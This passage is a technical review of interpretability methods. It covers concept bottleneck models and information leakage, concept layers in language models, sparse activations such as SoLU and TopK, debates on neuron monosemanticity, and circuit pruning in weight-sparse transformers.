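*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Here *x* is the input, *ĉ* is the list of predicted concept values and *ŷ* is the answer. The training data must include the true concept values *c* as well as the true answer *y*. There are three ways to train the model:

- **Independent:** *g* learns to predict the concepts from the input, and *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
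- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss. At λ = 0, this is a standard network with one narrow layer.

Suppose that *f* grades arthritis by the formula

severity = 0.2 + 0.6 · (joint narrowing) + 0.5 · (bone spurs)

and that *g* predicts 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs. The severity is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.9. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that concept to 0, and the severity drops to 1.4. This is an intervention on a concept. A standard network has no unit reserved for bone spurs, so the radiologist would not know what to change.

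Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

| Model | X-ray grading error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on x-rays but increased it somewhat on birds. Correcting two concepts lowered the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

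The "bone spurs" unit in a concept bottleneck tracks bone spurs because it was trained to match radiologists' labels. This is the clearest case of a constraint supplying the feature it displays, so finding the unit is not a discovery. A codebook learns its codes without labels, so finding a code for months at least shows what is useful to the network. A standard network might spread the bone-spur feature across many units, in which case the constraint moved it into one, or it might not have the feature at all.

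Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their standard networks to predict the same concepts. On x-rays, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottleneck. On birds, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck. So the standard networks contained much of the concept information, but linear probes recovered less of it than the bottleneck did.

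The x-ray result is better evidence than the bird result. In the bird data, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a probe could get "black wings" right by detecting the species, even if the network had no separate feature for wings. X-rays with the same severity can have different concept labels.

### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept's value can contain information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bird without a gray breast. A person would label the concept "gray breast" 0, but a model might output 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a gray head. The second part of the model can then use that extra information. Researchers call this leakage. It mainly affects "soft" bottlenecks, which pass on probabilities or other continuous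 values, rather than "hard" ones, which pass on only yes or no.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by reducing the x-ray bottleneck to a single concept. They compared each one-concept model with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the concept's true value. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept, while the jointly trained model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, so the jointly trained unit must have carried other information about the x-ray. Independently trained models did about as well as the oracle.

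Concept probabilities can carry extra information even without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in images of digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. Since both concepts were always false, accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probabilities varied with the shape of the digit. The "is a 4" value had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result on two datasets with deliberately uninformative concepts, where soft concepts gave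 high accuracy and hard ones gave about 50%.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows how much information can leak. The input depended on three independent random numbers, and the task was to tell whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of only the first two. Those signs determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the answer depends on the third number.

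The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. A model given only the two true signs would tie on a quarter of these pairs, so its AUC could be at most 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. It could do this by, for example, outputting 0.95 for "the first number is positive" when the third is also positive, and 0.85 when it is not. Both values mean yes, but the difference between them reveals the third sign. Each of the two units predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

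Leakage also undermines interventions. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared soft and hard bottlenecks on the bird photographs.

| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with each concept predicted from the image and earlier concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

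The soft model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted every concept correctly, yet it was among the most accurate at identifying species. The first column is a strict test because one wrong concept out of 112 counts as failure, and Koh and colleagues found an average error of only 3% per concept in a model with the same λ. Havasi and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence. When they replaced predicted concepts with the true ones, the jointly trained soft models became less accurate at identifying species, because the replacement erased the leaked information.

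Even when a model predicts a concept accurately, the prediction may not depend on the part of the image that the concept describes. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. In these maps, the wing-pattern concept depended on the whole bird, and the leg-colour concept did not depend on the leg. They acknowledge that saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottlenecks. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points to the species-level labels instead. If every photograph of a crow is labelled "black wings", even when the wings are hidden, a model can predict the label equally well from the crow's head. The paper calls for tests with concepts labelled separately for each image.

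Whatever the cause, a unit's label may not describe how the unit works, even in the constrained model. This casts doubt on premise 1 of the argument from a constrained model to a standard one, which is that the constrained model works as the researcher thinks.

### Measuring and limiting leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

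Leakage between concepts: *I*(*ĉᵢ*; *cⱼ*) > *I*(*cᵢ*; *cⱼ*)

Leakage about the answer: *I*(*ĉᵢ*; *y*) > *I*(*cᵢ*; *y*)

In the digit experiment, the true concepts never vary, so they contain no information about the answer and the right-hand side of the second line is zero. Accuracy of 69% is possible only if the predicted values contain information about the answer.

Hard concepts block these in-between values but usually reduce accuracy. They also don't fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe much of the data. Havasi and colleagues kept hard concepts and added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables to carry information the named concepts leave out. When they withheld some of the concepts during training, the side channel restored the accuracy of a soft model, and interventions on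 the named concepts still worked.

They also defined a completeness score:

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

*C* is the share of the input's information about the answer that the true concepts also contain. In the example with three numbers, the answer carries one bit of information. The signs of the first two numbers determine the answer half the time and otherwise leave it at even odds, so they supply half a bit. The input supplies nearly the whole bit, so *C* is about 0.5.

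*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) links leakage to incomplete concept sets. But Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models using a complete set and found that the soft models still leaked. They blame concept predictors that treat each concept separately and so can't represent, for example, that fur and scales exclude each other.

Researchers can also search for better concepts. Feng and colleagues start with a small set, often about five, and repeatedly drop one. A language model uses part of the data to propose replacements, and the rest of the data determines whether a replacement is likely to enter the set. The resulting models were more accurate than other interpretable methods and, in some settings, than black-box models.

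Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so blocking all leakage makes models inaccurate. Leakage also need not spoil interventions if the model is also trained with true concepts in place of predicted ones. This is a good argument for building leaky models, but not for trusting their labels as descriptions of mechanisms. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong when the bottleneck passes on only yes-or-no values, because those values fully determine the model's answer, even if there are too few of them for it to answer correctly.

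### Concept layers in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, 2024) added a concept layer to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, for classifying text. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class and used a separate model to score how closely each text matched each concept. They trained RoBERTa and the concept layer to reproduce these scores, then trained a linear layer to choose the class from the concepts.

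| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy with raw scores | Accuracy with corrected scores | Standard RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The corrected models match standard RoBERTa, but the correction uses each text's true class. It sets a concept's score to zero whenever that class differs from the one ChatGPT listed the concept under. If "great acting" is a concept for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a zero. The units may therefore learn partly to detect the class, which is leakage built into the training labels. Sun and colleagues also built versions that generate text and detect toxic requests.

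*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained from scratch to fill in missing amino acids in proteins. The models have 718 concepts, including biophysical properties and biological functions. Each prediction is a linear function of the concepts and an "unknown" vector, which is trained to contain different information from the concepts. The table compares the models' perplexity on antibodies with that of two standard protein models from earlier work, LBSTER and ESM2.

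| Parameters | Concept bottleneck | LBSTER | ESM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24M | 4.29 | 8.20 | – |
| 150M | 3.20 | 2.97 | 4.84 |
| 650M | 2.48 | – | 3.41 |
| 3B | 2.50 | – | 3.01 |

The bottleneck doesn't visibly hurt prediction, although the models compared differ in more than the bottleneck. Interventions changed the properties of generated proteins about three times as much as similar instructions did in other models. But the concepts can explain only part of each prediction. The model computes them once from a summary of the whole protein, so they favour the same amino acids at every gap. If the model prefers different amino acids at different gaps, that difference has to come through the unknown vector.

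The largest example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its training on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. Between the transformer and the unembedding, a concept module splits the final state *h* into three parts:

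*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, which the researchers derived from automatic labels on millions of documents. The second, *u*, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers without labels. The third, *ε*, is the remainder. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

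This is much looser than Koh and colleagues' bottleneck. The remainder is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*, so the three parts always add up to the original state, and one could split any transformer's final state this way. The constraint comes from the training process, which trains the named concepts to match their labels and the discovered ones to cover the rest, and randomly drops parts of the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

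Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction goes through concepts by taking the absolute size of each part's contribution to the logit:

(|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

Steerling's average is 0.876, which leaves about 12% for the remainder. The score combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction people can read. Contributions of 6, 1 and 1 from named concepts, discovered concepts and the remainder give the same score, 0.875, as contributions of 1, 6 and 1. The score also doesn't account for contributions that cancel each other. Contributions of 4, −3 and 1 again give 0.875, but the remainder supplies half of the final logit.

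The discovered concepts may also be hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues argue that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. But to save parameters, they confined the vectors of all 100,000 discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, so many of them must overlap. For the named concepts, a language model rated how well each label fits the words its concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues also point out that exact arithmetic doesn't rule out leakage. A concept called "sports" might also encode gender, and its contribution to the logit would still be correct.

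To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Steerling's developers trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the reduction is small and does not grow with scale. The evidence is weakest for the smallest models, where the module can make up most of the parameters (about 89% at the 10-million-parameter size, compared with 4% in Steerling). Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts because those models differ from Steerling in many other ways. These performance comparisons also don't test whether standard models use the same concepts.

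### What a bottleneck can show about a standard model

A bottleneck without leakage can show that a list of concepts is sufficient for a task. Margeloiu and colleagues' oracle, which was given the true values of all ten x-ray concepts, had an error of 0.16, far below that of any model that worked from the x-ray. The completeness score estimates how much a shorter list leaves out. Both results are about the task, and they show what a standard model could use.

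A standard model may use different features from a concept bottleneck model. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottlenecks. The concepts were just as available to the standard model, but it had relied more on the background.

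A post-hoc bottleneck gives more direct evidence. Researchers freeze a standard model, train a map from its activations to named concepts, and train a simple predictor on those concepts. Because the model's weights don't change, accurate concept predictions show that the standard model encodes the concepts, subject to the usual cautions about probes. Sun and colleagues trained RoBERTa's weights along with the concept layer, so their models can't show this about the original RoBERTa.

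But a model can encode a concept without using it. Suppose a frozen language model's state contains two numbers, *p* and *q*, where *p* is 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 otherwise, and *q* is 1 if the nearest noun is plural and 0 otherwise. The model scores "are" above "is" by 4*q* − 2, so *p* doesn't affect its choice. A post-hoc bottleneck trained to predict the correct verb would still learn to use *p*.

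| Beginning of sentence | *p* | *q* | Bottleneck: 4*p* − 2 | Standard model: 4*q* − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 1 | 1 | 2 ("are") | 2 ("are") |
| The key | 0 | 0 | −2 ("is") | −2 ("is") |
| The key to the cabinets | 0 | 1 | −2 ("is") | 2 ("are") |

The standard model encodes the subject's number but doesn't use it, whereas the bottleneck does. Because the two agree on most sentences, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the standard model uses it too. Training the bottleneck to predict the standard model's choices instead of the correct verbs would help, provided the data included sentences like the third.

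The more direct test is to change *p* in the standard model and see whether its verb changes, which it would not in this example. The test is harder in a real network because, as Koh and colleagues warn, knowing a direction that predicts a concept well isn't enough to change that concept alone. If the subject and nearest noun usually agree in number, a probe for the number of one may partly detect the number of the other, and moving the state along the probe's direction would then change both. Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting the direction on sentences in which the two nouns differ in number, and by checking that the edit doesn't change the output of a separate probe for the nearest noun.

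## Sparse activations and the neurons of standard models

A concept bottleneck has readable units because people chose and labelled them. Activation sparsity needs no labels and instead lets only a few neurons respond strongly to any one token, in the hope that each will specialise in a single feature. How much difference this makes depends on how much the neurons of standard transformers already mix features. In 2026, several groups reported that they do so less than most of the field had believed.

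### Softmax linear units

In many transformers, each MLP neuron's activation depends only on its own input. With the common GeLU function, a neuron with input *x* outputs roughly *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

The neurons now compete, because a large input to one shrinks the outputs of all the others.

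With SoLU alone, a model performed like a standard model 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation right after SoLU eliminated this loss in performance. At sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the SoLU models performed about as well as standard models with 0.95 to 1.05 times as many parameters.

But the fix partly undoes the constraint. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and a feature can either activate one of them or spread over four, with an activation vector of the same length in both cases.

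| | Feature in one neuron | Feature spread over four |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, then seven zeros | 1, 1, 1, 1, then four zeros |
| After SoLU | 1.03, then seven zeros | 0.18 four times, then four zeros |
| Length after SoLU | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| After normalisation | 2.65, then −0.38 seven times | 1 four times, then −1 four times |
| Length after normalisation | 2.83 | 2.83 |

SoLU shrinks a feature spread over four neurons much more than the same feature on a single neuron, but normalisation then gives both versions the same length again. The spread-out feature does become weaker when another neuron is strongly active. If a fifth neuron has an input of 4, the gap between the four neurons and the silent ones drops from 2 to 0.04 after normalisation. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models have two tiers of features for this reason: some line up with neurons and dominate when present,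 and others are represented by small activations and matter mainly when the first kind is absent.

To measure readability, three of the researchers judged neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages in which it was strongly active, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU and about 35% without. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 42% (25 neurons) with SoLU and 33% (20 neurons) without, a difference that chance could easily produce. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU doesn't account for all of the improvement.

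The test also looked only at strong activations, which SoLU makes easier to interpret. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, weak activations were far more often unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded. But Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several otherwise.

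SoLU was more useful as a source of hypotheses. The SoLU researchers had made almost no progress on early MLP neurons in standard models, but in the SoLU models they found many that respond to whole words made of several tokens, such as one that activates on the "ing" in "Trending". Kaplan et al. and Busigin & Pinter later found that early MLPs in standard Llama models assemble words from fragments. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that early layers of standard models represent many features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers seem to have dedicated neurons. SoLU therefore probably moved these early features into single neurons rather than creating them.

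### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a stricter rule, which sets most activations to exactly zero:

MLP(*x*) = *V*ₒᵤₜ · TopK(ReLU(*V*ᵢₙ*x*))

TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and discards the rest. Their main model has five layers, a residual stream of width 256 and 8,192 neurons per layer, and *K* is 8. They trained it on TinyStories, the children's stories that Tamkin and colleagues also used. A neuron that is never among the top eight gets no gradient and can't recover. So every 1,000 steps they gave new random weights to neurons that were almost never active, but 3.5% of neurons still ended up dead.

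The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and values of *K*. Across these, the loss falls roughly in proportion to

*M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Width matters more than the number of active neurons, so cutting *K* from 64 to 8 costs only as much as making the layer 2.3 times narrower. Against a model with no limit at all, the price is higher. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer matches the loss of the sparse model with 8,192.

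A language model read the passages in which a neuron was most active and wrote a description of the neuron. It then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into ten where the neuron was active and ten where it was not. The interpretability score is the average accuracy over 100 neurons, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
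| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, loss-matched | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, width-matched | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, *K* = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the gain over the loss-matched model as 43%. The gain is larger when measured from chance. The sparse model scores 0.366 above chance, compared with 0.105 for the loss-matched model and 0.167 for the width-matched model. Sparsity explains most of the difference between the sparse and loss-matched models, and width explains a little. But each setting had only one training run, so the intervals can't cover variation between runs.

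The sparse model also has an advantage on this score that has little to do with meaning. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations is least likely to predict its weak ones, and the top-*k* rule removes most of those. Testing the dense neurons again with their weak activations set to zero would show how much of the gap remains.

Circuits in the sparse model are small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. The model kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 MLP neurons were switched off, and 20% when only those 11 were switched off. Some of the 11 respond to words such as "for" and "to", one tracks hunger, and later ones promote "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. These small counts are less surprising given that only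 40 neurons are active at any token, eight in each of five layers.

### A reference for other tools

The Sparse Transformer can also be used to test sparse autoencoders and transcoders, whether or not standard transformers share its mechanisms. By construction, the output of each MLP is a sum of eight vectors from a list of 8,192. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are designed to recover this kind of sum, so their results can be checked against the known vectors.

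Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, each with a list of 8,192 vectors, eight of them active at a time. For each true output vector, they found the most similar vector on the learned list, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, which puts their typical matches 45 and 62 degrees from the true vector. The best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of roughly 0.24.

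The autoencoder failed even though its task was easier. It only had to reconstruct the MLP's output from that same output, whereas the transcoder had to predict it from the MLP's input. The data also matched the autoencoder's assumptions exactly. It still learned a different set of vectors, although its reconstruction error was only 3.8% of the output's variance, compared with 1% for the transcoder. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a tool has found the units a network computes with. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a tool that must reproduce a computation has fewer ways to be accurate for the wrong reasons.

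The transcoder has the same form as the sparse MLP, which might give it an unfair advantage. But it still scored higher in every comparison when the test was repeated with different numbers of active units and with two other sparsity rules, so that the forms no longer matched. With four active units, it scored 0.661 against 0.378.

The negative result carries over to standard models better than the positive one. A tool that misses the true vectors when its assumptions hold is unlikely to do better when those assumptions may fail. The transcoder's advantage could shrink in a dense MLP, where hundreds of neurons may contribute to each output and nobody knows of a true short list of contributors.

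### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

The superposition hypothesis holds that standard neurons are polysemantic because a narrow layer imitates a much wider sparse one. If so, compressing a sparse layer should produce neurons like those in standard models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the middle layer of the sparse model. They used only the layer's inputs and outputs and minimised squared error. The MLP's final error was 7.8% of the variance.

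For each sparse neuron, they averaged every dense neuron's activity over the inputs where the sparse one was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total. The second number mostly follows from the first, because there are eight sparse neurons for each dense one and 8 × 20 = 160.

One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which promoted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons. The weights showed the same mixing. A dense neuron's outgoing vector had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the weighted average of the sparse vectors it combined, compared with 0.15 when the weights were shuffled.

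This result demonstrates well what compression does, but it is weak evidence about where polysemantic neurons in ordinary models come from. The student had to reproduce a function that already contained 8,192 separate units with an eighth as many neurons, so it had to mix them. A dense model that learns from text has no such target. It could learn fewer features, or different ones that fit its neurons better. In the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, networks often dropped their less important features instead of representing them all.

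Existing models are enough to test this. Like the sparse model, the loss-matched dense model has 1,024 neurons per layer, and it was trained on the same stories in the same order. One could run both models on the same text and count how many sparse neurons each middle-layer neuron in the dense model combines. A count near 150, with mixtures like the student's, would support the compression account. Repeating the count between two separately trained sparse models would show how closely to expect any two models' neurons to match.

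### How mixed are the neurons of large standard models?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders were flawed because they measured the entries of the MLP's output vector, which have no special meaning, instead of the neurons themselves.

Their main test was how Llama 3.1 8B, a standard transformer, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and set the others to their average activations. At equal faithfulness, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features until the researchers improved the ranking method. The improved method traces the verb preference back through the network in one pass, holding the normalisation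 divisors, attention weights and gating factors fixed so that the remaining computation is linear. It identified about 200 neurons that reproduced nearly all of the model's preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

So a standard transformer can choose verbs using a few hundred of its roughly 460,000 MLP neurons, and no constraint was needed to find them. The attention heads were left running during the test, so the result doesn't cover the whole mechanism. A small circuit also isn't necessarily readable, since 200 polysemantic neurons could choose verbs as well as 200 monosemantic ones.

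A case study gives some evidence on readability. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that earlier work had found in a different model using transcoders. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. But the 23 neurons were picked by hand and leave most of the circuit unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that complete circuits are still too large for people to interpret easily.

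Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons have one main job. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open standard model. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and the audit treats each sign as a separate "pole". It estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in the older GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

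The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out, because they come from different models and were obtained with different tools and standards for success. Cammarata counts a neuron as having one job if its other uses grew out of the first, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting "iy" and later also responded to "diy" and then "do it yourself". This history explains the neuron's behaviour, but someone told only that it detects "iy" would not predict its response to "do it yourself", and the neuron would do badly on a test like Korznikov and colleagues'.

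Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers this definition too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Tests of readability also need a control, because people can find patterns in almost anything. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes baselines of this kind and concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

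Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by their inputs in some cases and by their outputs in others. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but has one meaning if judged by what it writes. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

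These results are some evidence against treating the distilled student's neurons as representative of standard ones. The student's outgoing vectors are mixtures, so its neurons should often write several unrelated concepts at once, which Shone and Dunlap rarely saw in the models they tested. The contrast is only suggestive because the models differ enormously in size and training. Applying the output test to the student and to Korznikov and colleagues' dense models would allow a fair comparison.

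Neurons are also useful without any extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### What is left for constraints to do

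If large standard models already have mostly readable neurons, constraining activations may only give small models the readability that larger models have anyway. Korznikov and colleagues' dense models became somewhat easier to interpret as they got wider, from 0.565 to 0.667, and Cammarata reports that larger models learn narrower neurons. The SoLU results fit this explanation less well. SoLU's advantage shrank in the largest model because the SoLU neurons were harder to read, not because the standard neurons had improved.

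Architecture may matter as much as size for how sparse and readable neurons are. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token to a few sub-networks, have made language models sparser. But sparse routing alone may not make neurons readable. Korznikov and colleagues consider the units of mixture-of-experts models polysemantic, and Cammarata found them about as readable as those of dense models.

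The case for constraining activations to get readable neurons is therefore weaker than it was in 2022. Some of it remains, because the 2026 audits describe a neuron's main function but provide less information about its weak activations, where Elhage and colleagues found hidden features. Nanda has a related worry that even if we can understand some of what each neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture.

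Readable neurons would also leave the connections between them unexplained. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 most important neurons for the verb task, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the model's preference, which is too many for a person to read. Weight-sparse training directly reduces that number by removing most of the connections, whereas limiting the number of active neurons does not.

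## Weight-sparse transformers and whether their circuits are faithful

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI calls weight sparsity a very straightforward way to ensure that features interact sparsely, though with a severe training penalty. He considers having to train a special model a drawback, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean. But a clean circuit is useful evidence about standard transformers only if it accurately describes how the sparse model works, which is premise 1 of the argument from sparse models to standard ones.

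### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of width 2,048. After every training step, the researchers kept the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They steadily lowered the share they kept from 100% to its target during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

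Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a lost connection can return, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept at that step. The rule also covers embeddings and biases. Two other design choices make the models easier to interpret. In most parts of the network, only a quarter of the activations can be non-zero. A separate dense table records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs.

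Much of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation for training and use comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on the units built for this work and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. It can't use the faster units efficiently when the non-zero weights are scattered.

Making a model sparser at a fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge a year later.

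### Finding a circuit by pruning

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they delete as much of the model as they can. The units of deletion, called nodes, are very small: a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a single channel through which a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. Each node gets a number *τ* between −1 and 1. The node stays if *τ* is positive, and otherwise its activation is fixed at its average over the training text. The model's weights stay frozen while training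 adjusts the values of *τ* to minimise

task loss + *c* · (number of nodes kept)

where *c* sets the price of a node. Keeping or deleting is an all-or-nothing step, so training uses an approximate gradient, as it does for codebooks. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. After pruning, the researchers also rescale and shift the logits to fit the task, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

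At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference may come from the main measure of size, which counts edges. Ten neurons that each read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but at most 40 if each neuron has only four incoming weights. The smaller count makes a circuit easier for a person to trace, but it doesn't mean that the sparse model takes fewer steps.

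In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuit, which severely damaged the model's performance on the task. The circuit's nodes are therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

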